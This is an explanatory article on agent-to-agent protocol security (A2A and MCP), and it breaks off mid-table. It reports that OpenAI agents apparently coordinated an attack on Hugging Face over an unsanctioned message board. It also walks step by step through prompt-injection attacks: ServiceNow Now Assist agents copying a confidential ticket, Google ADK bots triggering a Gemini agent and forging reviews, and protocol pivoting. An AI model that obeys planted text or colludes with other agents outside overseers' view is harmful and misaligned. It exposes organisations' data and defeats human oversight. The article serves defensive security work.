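# AI agents inside one vendor's platform and across vendors: the security of agent-to-agent protocols

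## Vendor platforms, open marketplaces and the trust each assumes

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a database or a payment service, that carries out multi-step tasks with little human input. For example, an agent might read a restaurant's stock list every night and reorder whatever has run low. Companies now often divide such work among several agents, which pass tasks to one another. These agents may all belong to one company, or one may pass a task to an agent that another company built and runs. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that Google published in 2025, gives agents from different makers a common way to find one another and exchange tasks. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to its tools and data.

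The security of a handover between two agents depends on who controls them. A company that runs both agents can inspect and stop either one. When the agents belong to different companies, each company controls only its own and has to decide how far to believe what the other says about its agent and the work done.

### The basic terms

Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, describe a restaurant manager's agent that needs an ingredient urgently. It reads the restaurant's stock through MCP and asks suppliers' agents over A2A for prices and delivery times. The agent that requests work, here the restaurant's, is the client agent, and the supplier's agent that does the work is the remote agent. According to the project's documentation (A2A Protocol, *Key Concepts in A2A*), the client can also be an ordinary application. These roles apply to a single exchange.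 If the supplier's agent then asks a haulier's agent for a delivery slot, it is the remote agent to the restaurant and the client agent to the haulier. This sequence is a delegation chain.

The principal is the person or organization that an agent acts for. Here the principal is the restaurant, which pays the bill no matter which agent placed the order.

Authentication establishes who is calling, as when the supplier's server checks the login token in a request to verify that the restaurant's agent sent it. Authorization determines what that caller may do. The server might let the restaurant's agent collect quotes on its own but require a manager's approval for large orders. Much of the trouble between agents arises when a system identifies the caller correctly but gives it the wrong permissions.

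Attestation is a third party's signed statement that a claim about an agent is true, such as an auditor's confirmation that the supplier's agent belongs to a licensed wholesaler. A supplier's signature on its own claims is weaker. A2A lets the owner of a remote agent sign its Agent Card, the file that states the agent's name, address, skills and login requirements. Jones and Blount explain that clients can then verify that nobody has altered the file. The signature does not show that the agent can do what the card lists. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), an academic security analysis of the protocol, found that the skills listed on the card are only the owner's assertions and that A2A has no mechanism for attesting them.

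A trust boundary is the line beyond which another party controls a system's input, so the system has to check it. The supplier's quote crosses one on its way to the restaurant's agent, and it might contain an instruction to send back the prices that rival suppliers have offered. The agent may comply, because its language model takes in the quote and the user's instructions as one stream of text. This is prompt injection, text in an agent's input that the agent obeys as if it were an instruction from its user.

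The restaurant's agent would then also be a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone tricks into using its rights for a party who lacks them, since the agent may read the rivals' prices and the supplier may not. Confused deputies existed before language models and can occur without one. Schifter (2026), in *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, gives an example from Eon, a cloud data company whose customers can connect an outside agent to Eon's assistant by pasting in a web address. A malicious customer could paste an address inside Eon's private network, which Eon's server can reach and the customer cannot. Eon therefore checks every address it receives this way, including the address of the server that issues the agent's login tokens.

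### Four arrangements, from closed to open

Agents can work together inside one company's product, in an open market where the parties don't know each other, or in settings between the two. The table orders four arrangements by openness. Its entries follow from whose servers the agents run on, not from any standard, and a contract can change them.

| Arrangement | Who runs the agents | Who issues identities | Who can read the logs | Who can switch an agent off |
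|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor's platform | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor, and customers as far as the vendor lets them | The vendor |
| One company's network, agents from several makers | The company, or each maker on its own cloud | The company, through its staff and software accounts | The company for traffic between agents; a maker for what happens inside an agent it hosts | The company, by withdrawing access; a maker that hosts its own agent |
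| Named partner companies | Each partner runs its own | Each partner, for its own agents | Each partner, on its own side | Each partner, for its own agents; the other can only cut the connection |
| Open marketplace | Unrelated parties | No common issuer, unless the marketplace operator acts as one | Each party, on its own side | The agent's owner; an operator can remove the listing |

Eon's assistant, Buzz, began as the most closed kind of agent system. A root agent passes each question to a specialist agent and assembles the reply. About twenty specialists run in the same service, and Schifter considers an ordinary function call enough of a boundary between them. The agents don't have to prove their identity to one another because Eon wrote the whole system and can see all of it. This design assumes that agents under one operator have no reason to distrust one another, but it doesn't account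 for the text they may have read.

Even a single company may want stricter separation between its own agents. Eon moved its triage agent out of the shared service partly because that agent holds credentials for production systems, which the assistant should not have. Eon still owns both agents, can read their logs and can shut down either one.

A2A's designers mainly had the second arrangement in mind. Google's launch post, *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025), describes customers whose agents would work across all their business applications. In its example, a hiring manager asks one agent for candidates, that agent consults specialised agents, and another later helps with background checks. In *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (Axios, 2026), the Google Cloud vice-president Rao Surapaneni says the starting hypothesis was that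 customers were deploying agents from several technology providers. In that setting, one customer has a contract with every maker and can give each agent an account or withdraw it. But the customer may not be able to see how an agent produces its answers. If a maker hosts its agent on its own cloud, the customer sees only the requests and the answers, and the maker keeps the record of everything in between.

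When named partners connect their agents, no one controls both sides. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes the largest public example. Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, its operating system's assistant, and the agents inside apps on its HarmonyOS platform. Tencent's WeChat is among the first major apps to connect this way to assistants from Huawei and other phone makers, so that users can start messages and calls through the assistant. Huawei and Tencent can each refuse the other's requests, but neither can turn off the other's agent or read its internal records.

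Eon has a similar relationship with its customers. An administrator can plug in an agent that the customer's own team built, on software that Eon does not run and whose source code it will never see. The administrator supplies an address and credentials, Eon's system fetches the Agent Card, and the next question can go to the new agent. Eon kept one control, a setting that determines whether its assistant may pick the agent unprompted or only when a user names it. This setting affects only Eon's assistant and does not stop the customer's agent from running. A2A itself offers little more control. Under A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a client can ask the remote agent to cancel a task, and the agent will try to do so, but success is not guaranteed.

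In an open marketplace, the parties lack even a prior agreement. A client may find an agent in a catalog and hire it without ever having dealt with its owner. A2A defines a common format for describing agents, the Agent Card, but does not provide the catalog. Jones and Blount note that the protocol prescribes no single global registry, so an organization can use a public catalog, run an internal one or enter the addresses of known agents by hand. Vetting therefore depends on whoever runs the catalog. *Announcing a complete developer toolkit for scaling A2A agents on Google Cloud* (Surapaneni and Stephens, 2025) presents tools for building, deploying, evaluating and selling agents on Google's cloud. An operator that both lists and hosts an agent can stop it outright, which makes this kind of marketplace close to a vendor's platform with agents written by outsiders. An operator that only stores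 addresses can only delete an entry, and clients that already have the address can keep calling the agent.

### Why a tool server and an outside agent call for different trust

In both MCP and A2A, a client sends a structured request to a server and receives a result. The protocols differ in how much the server decides.

Under MCP, a host (the application in which the agent runs) connects to servers that offer tools (functions the agent can call), read-only data and reusable prompt templates. Each tool comes with a description of its input and output. According to Jones and Blount, the host controls the connection and the security boundary around it. Lotfi and colleagues go further and describe MCP servers as subordinates under the host's full control. Under A2A, the remote agent acts on its owner's behalf. It can negotiate what the task covers, ask for more information, call its own tools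 and take hours to do the work.

The specification's name for this design is opaque execution. Agents cooperate using the capabilities they declare and the information they exchange, without revealing their plans or tools. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, lists only the card, a task identifier and the task's states as visible to the client, which also receives the results. A supplier would be unlikely to join a system that exposed its pricing rules to every customer, and Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that the design protects intellectual property and makes work across vendors possible. However, the client cannot verify how the remote agent arrived at its answer or what it did with the data and credentials it received.

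Schifter distinguishes MCP from A2A by which side decides what the answer means. An MCP server returns rows from a database, and the caller interprets them. Eon's data agent, which the assistant reaches over A2A, decides which tables to combine and what a phrase such as "active customer" means. An answer like "tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week" used to arrive without the query behind it or the age of the data, and the assistant repeated the number as fact. Eon then wrote an extension to A2A that sends the executed query, the sources and their freshness along with the answer. This is an improvement between agents that one company owns, but it offers less protection against a dishonest outside agent, which can invent the query as well as the figure.

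An MCP host does not always have full control, because another company may operate the server. The host then decides whether to call the server and what to send, but can see no further into it than into a remote agent. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) assigns MCP to internal tools and A2A to communication across organizations. Eon, however, uses A2A between agents that it owns. Jones and Blount's criterion fits these cases better, because it selects the protocol by the kind of interaction and allows one system to offer both interfaces.

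The difference can also disappear inside the client agent's model, where it matters most. Eon's software turns each Agent Card into a tool that the assistant can call. The assistant's model is then given a customer's agent as one more tool, and it selects that tool based on a description from the agent's own card. The developer has to add any extra safeguards that an independent party warrants outside the model.

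### The history and governance of A2A

Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 with more than 50 partner companies, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, took it over on 23 June (Linux Foundation, 2025). IBM's research division had launched a similar protocol, the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), in March 2025. *ACP Joins Forces with A2A* (Blair and Segal, 2025) announced on 29 August that ACP would merge into A2A, and IBM joined Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division AWS, Cisco, Salesforce, ServiceNow and SAP on the steering committee. Version 1.0 of A2A, the first stable specification, came out on 12 March 2026. On 17 August 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation that already housed MCP, announced that A2A was joining it. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) lists 1.0.1 as the stable version in November 2026 and 1.1 as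 a release candidate.

A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) presents the latest move as protection against control by a single vendor, and the Agentic AI Foundation points out that the protocol's backers include direct competitors. Both statements are about who may change the standard, not who answers for the agents that use it. The steering committee controls the specification, but A2A has no central operator, as Rijo notes, so nobody governing the protocol can read the traffic between two companies' agents or disconnect a dishonest one. Lotfi and colleagues reported their two most severe findings to the project's maintainers and are now working with the committee on changes to the specification.

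## Attacks between agents inside one platform or company

Security researchers have made agents attack one another even when one company runs them all. The company's controls apply to accounts and permissions, but the attacker works through the text an agent reads.

### What a single operator can enforce

An operator that issues every account knows who owns each agent. It can give each agent its own account, let the agent act with the rights of whoever is using it, or give it the same kind of account as human staff. This choice largely determines what an attacker gains by misleading the agent.

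The operator can also apply the same permissions to people and agents. ServiceNow, a platform companies use for help-desk tickets and other internal requests, has access rules that determine which tickets each user can open. These rules normally apply to an agent working for a user too, so the agent cannot open a ticket that the user could not.

Central logs can record a whole delegation chain, from a person's request to the last agent's action. If a user asked an agent to sort a ticket and the log records an email sent outside the company, an investigator can see that the work departed from the request and which agent sent the email.

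A company can shut down its own agents without anyone else's consent. When a researcher reported in June 2026 that outsiders could misuse two automated agents in one of Google's public code repositories, Google removed both agents within four weeks.

None of these controls identifies who wrote the instructions an agent followed. An account name in a log shows which agent acted, but a stranger may have written the instruction behind that action.

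### Second-order prompt injection in ServiceNow's Now Assist

In November 2025 AppOmni, which sells security software for business platforms, showed how a ServiceNow user with very few rights could obtain the contents of a ticket they were not allowed to open. Aaron Costello, then its head of security research, got an administrator's agents to copy the text. He calls the method second-order prompt injection. The attacker stores an instruction in a record and waits until someone with more rights asks an agent to work on that record, so the attacker never talks to the agent directly.

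The attack relies on a feature of Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI product, called agent discovery. An agent that cannot finish a task alone can find another agent and pass work to it, even if nobody has put the two in a common workflow. Three conditions have to hold, and all three held by default:

- The underlying language model has to support discovery. Customers could choose between ServiceNow's own model and one from Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, and both supported it.
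- The agents have to belong to the same team. ServiceNow automatically forms a team from the agents that a customer deploys to the same chat assistant, often without the customer realizing it.
- The agent that receives the work has to be marked as discoverable. ServiceNow sets this mark when the customer publishes the agent.

Two background components then arrange the handover. The ReAct engine manages the task and delegates parts of it. When it needs an agent for a part, the Orchestrator searches the team for the most suitable discoverable agent. AppOmni found that most users, and even many administrators, don't know these components exist.

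For his test, Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents on a channel that only an administrator could use. One categorizes incident tickets, which it does by reading and summarizing their fields. The other manages records and can read, create and update them across a large group of tables. He also created a user who could write tickets but could not read anyone else's. The attack then ran as follows:

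1. The low-privileged user created a ticket and put an instruction in its description field. Any agent reading the ticket was to fetch the description of a second, confidential ticket and copy it into this one before going on with its task. If the agent could not do this itself, it was to look for other agents that could.
2. The administrator asked the categorizing agent to deal with the new ticket.
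3. The categorizing agent read the description and treated the instruction as part of its job. It had no tool for updating records, so the platform brought in the record-management agent from the same team.
4. The record-management agent opened the confidential ticket and copied its description into the attacker's ticket.
5. The low-privileged user opened the ticket, which was the user's own, and read the confidential text.

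ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on the whole time.

The copying succeeded because the agents were running with an administrator's permissions. By default, Now Assist agents have the rights of the person who started the interaction, which normally stops people from using an agent to reach records they may not see. Here an administrator started the interaction, but the attacker had written the instruction. ServiceNow checked the administrator's rights, found that they covered both tickets, and let the agent proceed. The agents had become a confused deputy, using the administrator's rights to carry out the attacker's instruction. The access rules worked correctly both when they kept the attacker out of the confidential ticket and when they let the administrator's agent in.

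A single agent with both sets of tools would have been just as easy to misuse, but discovery made matters worse by undoing a separation that the customer appeared to have. The categorizing agent could use the tools of every discoverable agent in its team, so a review would have had to cover the whole team. Anyone who reviewed that agent alone would have concluded that it could read and summarize tickets and do little harm. In other tests, Costello used more complex instructions to get an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role. Where the platform could send email, he could also get agents to email confidential data out.

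When Costello reported this, ServiceNow replied that the agents were behaving as intended, and it revised its documentation to describe the risk more clearly. Costello agreed that nothing had malfunctioned, and that was what alarmed him. He told The Hacker News that this was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". ServiceNow's position is partly justified, since discovery is a feature, the administrator was entitled to copy the ticket, and customers control every setting involved. But ServiceNow chose the defaults, and a clearer warning helps only customers who read it and then review their settings.

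AppOmni recommends several changes to the settings. The most effective is to run powerful tools in supervised mode, where a person must approve each action, because the attack works only if the tools run without approval. AppOmni also advises customers to leave one system property off, as it is by default. When it is on, any agent with at least one unsupervised tool runs all its tools unsupervised, whatever their individual settings. Finally, customers can divide their agents into small teams, each with only the agents needed for one kind of task, which would have prevented the categorizing agent from finding another agent to do the copying.

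Supervision works only if an administrator notices that a request to copy text between tickets is not part of a categorizing job, and people who approve many such requests may stop reading them closely. Separating agents into teams reduces the damage, but, as AppOmni acknowledges, a misled agent can still misuse its own team's tools. AppOmni also advises continuous monitoring of agents, but it sells a product that does this, so it has an interest in that advice. The other measures are configuration changes.

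Costello showed that the attack can work, and ServiceNow's reply supports his description of the mechanism. He does not report a success rate or any case of a criminal using the method against a company.

### A public bot with a collaborator's account at Google

In the Now Assist attack, the agents used an administrator's rights, whereas at Google a bot that dealt with the public had elevated rights of its own. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), written for Pillar Security, which sells security for AI agents, describes the Google case. The case involves the Agent Development Kit (ADK), Google's toolkit for building agents, whose Python code is in a public repository on the code-hosting site GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account can report a problem there (an "issue") or propose a code change (a "pull request").

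The repository's maintainers used agents to handle this traffic. A triage agent read pull requests from the public and could label them and comment on them. Only people with the right standing in the project could start a second, more powerful agent, which was based on Google's Gemini model. They did so by posting a comment beginning with "@gemini-cli", and the agent took the rest of the comment as its instructions.

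The triage agent posted its comments through an account called adk-bot. Lisichkin noticed that this was a normal user account, not one of the special accounts GitHub provides for automated software. It had collaborator status, and the triage agent operated it with a personal access token (a string of characters used in place of a password). Permission to start the Gemini agent depended on who had posted the comment, and collaborators were allowed. An outsider who could get the triage agent to post a comment beginning with "@gemini-cli" could therefore start the Gemini agent and write its instructions.

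Lisichkin tested the idea in Pillar's copy of the setup, not in Google's repository. At first the model ignored his planted instructions, because its system prompt (the standing instructions from its developers) had it follow the project's rules for contributions. He then wrote a pull request that obeyed those rules, with a plausible summary of a bug fix, test results and a statement that the contributor had signed the required agreement. He ended it with a note telling the triage agent that changes to this part of the code went through an automated reviewer first, and that triage started the reviewer by posting a comment beginning with "@gemini-cli". The triage agent posted the comment, and the Gemini agent started and listed its tools.

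The list included a tool for running shell commands, which Lisichkin had thought was unavailable. He checked the agent's settings and found no limits on its tools, so an attacker could have made the agent run any command on the machine it ran on. The attacker could then have used that access to take the token that GitHub gives each automated job.

This token could not change the project's code, but it could edit other people's comments, dismiss reviews and approve changes in the name of GitHub's automation account. Lisichkin worked out how an attacker might combine these powers. The attacker submits a harmful change and waits for a human collaborator to look at it and ask for a review. A second pull request then carries the planted instruction to the agents. They use the stolen token to rewrite the collaborator's comment so that it appears to call for an automated check. They then approve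 the harmful change and replace the label that asks for review with one that marks the change as approved, so a maintainer who later opens the page sees a false record of a review.

Google acknowledged the problem and hardened the repository, but its reward panel decided that the impact did not merit a payment. The panel reasoned that a maintainer would still have had to merge the harmful change, and Google doesn't pay for reports of software supply chain attacks that depend on deceiving a person. Google also told Pillar that further internal processes would have prevented exploitation unless the attacker used more deception. It credited Pillar on its honorable mentions page.

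Google's argument addresses the consequences of the attack and does not dispute the route from one agent to the other. The argument is more reassuring if the maintainer rereads the code before merging it, since they may well catch the harmful change. A maintainer who relied on earlier reviews would be trusting reviews that the attacker had forged.

The same gap appeared again over the weekend after Lisichkin's discovery, when the repository gained two workflows built on Antigravity, another Google toolkit for agents. The first analyzed issues whenever an outsider opened or updated them. The second wrote code to fix an issue when a trusted person commented "/adk-issue-fix". The first workflow also posted as adk-bot, so an outsider could plant text in an issue to get it to post the command.

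More was at stake this time because the fixing workflow had access to adk-bot's long-lived access token, a Google API key and a key to a Google Cloud account. Its main safeguard was a filter that let the agent run only commands beginning with "git" or "gh", two standard tools for working with code repositories. But Git can start other programs, and nothing checked the files the agent wrote, so the agent could write a script and have Git run it. According to Lisichkin, anyone able to open an issue could have used this to run commands on the machine and take the keys.

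He cautioned that nobody outside Google could tell what the access token allowed, or whether it could have been used to write directly to the main code. Google later confirmed that the cloud key gave access to Vertex AI, its cloud service for AI models, among other things, in a project set up only for managing GitHub. It rated the impact as reduced because code goes through an additional internal import and review before it reaches Google's codebase. The fix was complete on 21 July 2026. When Pillar published its account on 3 August, the reward panel had not yet ruled on this report.

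Pillar somewhat overstates its evidence when it presents the ADK case as the first practical exploitation of one agent through another in a real production system. The faulty setup was in daily use, and another researcher had already made the live triage agent post a harmless test phrase. But Lisichkin demonstrated the step from the triage agent to the Gemini agent in a laboratory copy, and he doesn't report any attacker completing it at Google. He did find, however, that other people had been trying planted instructions on the repository.

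He mainly recommends that an agent have its own narrowly limited account, never one that belongs to a human role. Before one agent can start a more powerful one, the system should also require something that an attacker cannot forge by planting text. A comment from a trusted account is not enough if an agent writes that account's comments.

### Protocol pivoting

In the May 2026 preprint *Protocol Pivoting*, independent security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin introduced the term "protocol pivoting" for an attack on companies whose agents use several protocols, such as MCP and A2A. An attacker gets in through one protocol, then exploits the trust between connected systems to reach functions available only through another. Mohiuddin presents this as a new class of attack and argues that existing defenses miss it because the designers of each protocol assumed it would operate alone.

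*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) describes an attack in four steps. First, an agent processes content that contains a planted instruction. The agent follows the instruction and uses an MCP tool on an internal service. It then delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which trusts the task as much as it would trust the first agent. Finally, the second agent deals with an outside service under the first agent's identity. The paper is a working draft from June for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards and has not endorsed the draft.

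By October, several organizations had fixed flaws that Mohiuddin had reported to them. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists five of them whose MCP servers were vulnerable to server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker gets a server to send a request. Eon guards against this flaw by checking the addresses its customers paste in. Rapid7, a security company, fixed a different flaw in September. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, 2026) explains that an attacker could insert data into a query that Rapid7's server sends in GraphQL, a language for requesting data.

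| Organization | Affected software | Severity | Flaw or fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | MCP Toolbox for Databases, versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 | 8.0 out of 10 | Followed redirects to internal addresses; fixed in version 1.5.0 |
| JPMorgan Chase | MCP server for searching documentation | Medium, according to Mohiuddin | One of two tools fetched any web address it received; fix deployed |
| Weaviate, a database company | Module that connects to Google services | No score reported | Now accepts only Google's own addresses |
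| DINUM, the French government's digital directorate | MCP server for the national open-data platform | No score reported | Fetched web addresses that others supplied |
| City of Tangerang, Indonesia | MCP server | No score reported | SSRF, fixed |
| Rapid7 | Bulk Export MCP | 2.7 out of 10 | Injection into a GraphQL query; fixed in September |

*Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, a French news report, lists the United States government among the bodies that have acknowledged such vulnerabilities. But Stanciuc reports that, according to Mohiuddin, problems remain unresolved in five federal MCP servers, including one that handles claims by military veterans.

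Google's flaw is the best documented. The toolbox builds a web request from a path that an agent supplies. It cleaned up the path, but an attacker could still choose one that made the receiving server reply with a redirect to a different address. The toolbox followed the redirect without checking where it led, so the request could reach addresses inside the company's network. Google's fix checks addresses against lists of allowed and blocked ranges. It also guards against DNS rebinding, in which a domain name points to a harmless address during the check and to an internal one when the server connects.

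Google assigned the score of 8.0. NIST's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, showed no independent score when it appeared at the end of July. MITRE's public record of the flaw, *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), credits Mohiuddin with the discovery and reports no known exploitation.

Mohiuddin argued in May that if the problem lay in how people build MCP servers, teams with no code or owner in common would all make the same mistake. He regards the fixes as confirmation. Stanciuc's five cases support his argument, although one server was not built entirely independently. JPMorgan adapted it from a project by Amazon's cloud division, but the original never fetched addresses supplied by a caller, so JPMorgan's developers introduced the flaw themselves.

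Other specialists doubt that protocol pivoting is a new class of attack. According to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026), Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec, who has also studied attacks on MCP, considers it essentially a form of prompt injection. *Otto Support*, a review of flaws in other MCP software by the security firm Bishop Fox, describes SSRF as an old web vulnerability in a new form. An analysis quoted in the French report points out that the remedies for injection and SSRF have not changed in twenty years, but credits Mohiuddin with naming the combination, because a name prompts defenders and standards bodies to design against it.

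The published fixes support the doubters. Each one that Stanciuc or Antipov describes is for a single MCP server that accepted a harmful address or value, which an attacker could exploit through one misled agent. NIST's description of the Google flaw mentions a direct attacker or a malicious prompt, but no second agent. The Russian and French reports credit Mohiuddin with demonstrations in which one agent passes the instruction on to the next. But his June draft used test servers he had built to contain the flaws, and left testing on production systems to future work. The evidence that MCP servers often have SSRF flaws is therefore much stronger than the evidence that attackers can move from agent to agent and protocol to protocol in real companies.

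The term is still useful because the two descriptions lead to different fixes. A developer who sees only SSRF will fix the server, as Google and JPMorgan did, by checking every address at the moment of connection and limiting where the server can send requests. That protects the internal network from this server, but it doesn't stop an agent from accepting a planted task from another agent and carrying it out with some other tool. To stop that, the company has to check the task again at each handover, and neither protocol's own security measures cover a handover from one protocol to the other.

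### Why an internal sender is not proof of good intent

All of these designs relied on an agent's position inside the organization instead of evaluating what it asked for. Now Assist let an agent recruit any discoverable teammate. Google's workflow accepted a command from any collaborator, and in protocol pivoting the receiving agent accepts a task because it comes from inside the company. The senders really were internal, so stronger authentication would only have confirmed that they were.

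Developers have more reason to trust internal requests from conventional software than from agents. A conventional program sends only the kinds of request that its programmers wrote into it, so a request from the company's own billing software probably reflects what the company wants. An agent bases its requests on whatever it has read. If it has just read a stranger's ticket or pull request, its next message may ask for what the stranger wants, while still coming from a trusted sender. The receiving agent will have trouble noticing, because the task looks reasonable and the agent usually doesn't see the text behind it.

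Operators can also be wrong about which of their agents are in contact. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt for the AI evaluation organization METR, found that OpenAI's agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI had meant the agents to work independently on a test, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack.

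Antipov concludes that agents should treat a message from another agent with the same suspicion as input from outside. A sensitive action should need its own authorization, with a check on the details of the request and the network addresses involved. Security engineers call this principle zero trust, meaning that no request is approved just because it comes from inside the network. A single operator is well placed to apply this principle because it can change the rules for every agent at once.

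It is hard to decide which actions are sensitive enough to need a person's approval. AppOmni would have a person approve any tool that can create, read, update or delete records, or send email. Taken literally, this covers almost everything an office agent does, so a company that followed it would lose much of the benefit of having agents. Requiring approval only for writing and sending data would be less disruptive. In the Now Assist attack, this rule would have let the agents read the confidential ticket but stopped them before they copied its contents to a place where the attacker could see them. The rule would not be enough when an agent can send data through a read request, as with the flawed MCP servers, because a request to fetch a web address can carry confidential data in the address.

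## How one company's agent gives work to another's

When two companies connect their agents, no single operator can set rules for both. The companies share only a protocol and whatever contract they have signed. Suppose a customer asks a travel company's agent for a seat from Lisbon to Oslo, and that agent uses A2A to request the booking from an airline's agent. The travel company's agent is the client agent, and the airline's is the remote agent.

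The A2A Protocol specification uses three words that have fixed meanings in internet standards: MUST for a requirement, SHOULD for a recommendation that developers may depart from for a good reason, and MAY for an option. When agents connect, they compare only the first two numbers of the protocol's version, because patch releases such as 1.0.1, the current stable version, do not affect compatibility.

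### Finding the airline's agent and reading its card

The airline must make an Agent Card available. The card is usually at a fixed path on the airline's web domain, ending in `agent-card.json`, which Ghumare describes as the first place every tool looks. It should be readable without a login, because a new client needs it to find out how to log in.

The card is a file in JSON, a structured text format. The airline's might contain the following:

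| Field | Entry on the airline's card | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| `name` | Airline Booking Agent | Yes |
| `description` | Finds and books seats on the airline's own flights | Yes |
| `version` | 2.3.0 (the agent's version, not A2A's) | Yes |
| `provider` | Example Airline, with the address of its website | No |
| `supportedInterfaces` | The agent's HTTPS address, the message format it uses there, and A2A version 1.0 | Yes |
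| `capabilities` | Live updates: yes. Notifications to a client's web address: yes | Yes |
| `securitySchemes` | Partner login through OAuth 2.0, with separate permissions for searching fares and booking seats | No |
| `securityRequirements` | Partner login, with both permissions | No |
| `defaultInputModes` | Plain text, JSON | Yes |
| `defaultOutputModes` | JSON, PDF | Yes |
| `skills` | "Book a flight": searches fares and books a seat for a named passenger. Tags: flights, booking | Yes |
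| `signatures` | One signature, made with the airline's key | No |

A card can therefore be valid without naming the company behind the agent or any way of logging in. Skills are described in free text with tags and examples, and A2A has no standard definitions for them, so "book a flight" may include payment at one airline but only hold the seat at another. Ghumare points out that either the client's language model or a routing table written by the developer has to match the task to an agent. The developer also has to decide how to screen the text, because hostile wording in a card can mislead the client's model. The specification has rules for a card's format, addresses and signatures, but not its wording. It also doesn't specify how a catalog should check who submits an entry or remove a bad one.

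The airline MAY sign its card. Two programs can write the same card with different field order or spacing, and either difference would make the signature check fail. Before signing, the airline removes the signature field and puts the card into a standard form, with sorted fields and no unnecessary spaces. It then signs the result with its private key and attaches the signature, an identifier for the key and, optionally, a web address where clients can fetch the matching public key. A client puts the card it received into the same standard form and checks the signature. Clients SHOULD verify at least one signature before they trust a card, but many cards may be unsigned.

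According to the specification, a signature lets the client confirm that the card comes from the claimed provider, but this works only if the client has a reason to connect the key with that provider. An impostor can write a card in the airline's name, sign it with their own key and give an address where clients can fetch that key, and the signature will be valid. To catch this, the client must already have the airline's key or accept only a key from a domain it knows to be the airline's. The specification permits clients to keep a store of trusted keys but doesn't require one. Ghumare therefore treats the decision to trust the organization behind the key as a separate step.

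### Logging in

An Agent Card can offer five kinds of login: an API key (a fixed secret string), a standard web login header, OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect, and mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates. The airline in the example uses OAuth 2.0, so the travel company's agent gets a token with limited permissions from a login server and attaches it to every request.

The card shows which type of login the agent requires, but the client has to obtain its credentials outside A2A. Here, someone at the travel company would probably sign a contract with the airline and register the travel company's agent, and the airline would issue a client name and a secret. The client's software can discover the airline's agent automatically, but the two companies need to make arrangements like these before that agent will accept a booking.

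In the 1.0 text, the field that states which login a caller must use is named `securityRequirements` in the list of fields but `security` in the sample card. Software SHOULD ignore fields it doesn't recognize, so a client built from the list could overlook the login requirement on a card copied from the sample. Its request would then probably fail, because the server still has to check the caller.

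In production, both sides MUST use an encrypted connection. The client SHOULD check the airline's server certificate, the file that ties the server to its domain name. The airline's server MUST authenticate every request against its declared login requirements and reject any request with missing or invalid credentials. An early version of the specification, from when Google still hosted it, already had the rule about authenticating every request. But an agent that declares no login requirements has nothing to check. Ghumare's JavaScript example runs on the developer's own machine with authentication switched off, and a developer who reused it on a public server would have to remember to switch it on.

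Authorization is almost entirely up to the airline. Its server may, but need not, consider the skill requested, the action, its data policies and the permissions in the token. For example, it could let every partner search fares but allow only a few to book. These decisions apply to the travel company's software, since that is what logged in. A2A messages have no standard field for the customer's identity, so the airline depends on the travel company's agent to identify the customer.

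After logging in, the client may be able to fetch a fuller card. The airline might use this card to show partners a skill for negotiated business fares that it doesn't advertise publicly. The client SHOULD use the fuller card instead of the public one for the rest of the session.

### Sending the request

The travel company's agent now sends a message made up of one or more parts, each containing text, a file, a link to a file or structured data. The agent might write "Book the cheapest direct flight" in one part and put the route, date and price limit in another as structured data, so the airline's model has less to interpret.

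The client MUST also state which version of A2A it is using. If it doesn't, the server has to assume version 0.3, which labels messages and task states differently. Both versions will probably stay in use for some time. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business applications, moved its A2A connector from 0.3.0 to 1.0.0 on 3 August, almost five months after version 1.0 came out (*A2A Connector Release Notes*, 2026). The specification advises clients that need newer features not to switch automatically to an older version, because they could lose those features without noticing.

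The airline's agent can reply in two ways. For a simple question, such as one about the baggage allowance, it MAY send a message and keep no further record. For a booking, it would create a task, with an identifier that the server MUST generate itself. Unless the client asks for an immediate reply, the server responds only once the task has finished or paused. Another passage in the specification requires an immediate reply in all cases, but the rules for the setting that controls this make waiting the default. Ghumare warns that waiting often makes long tasks time out.

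If a request times out, the travel company's agent can't tell whether the airline received it. If the agent sends it again, the customer could end up with two seats. The sender gives every message an identifier, and A2A allows the airline's server to use it to detect duplicates but doesn't require this. Without that check, an attacker who finds a copy of a valid request and its token in a log could also resend the request. Encryption protects the request in transit but not in either company's files. A2A messages have no standard field for an expiry time or a signature, so replay protection depends on the implementer, who decides how long the server keeps identifiers and how soon tokens expire.

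### The task's states and its pauses

A task is always in one of nine states, although one of them is only a placeholder for an unknown state. The other eight would appear in the example as follows:

| State | In the example | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
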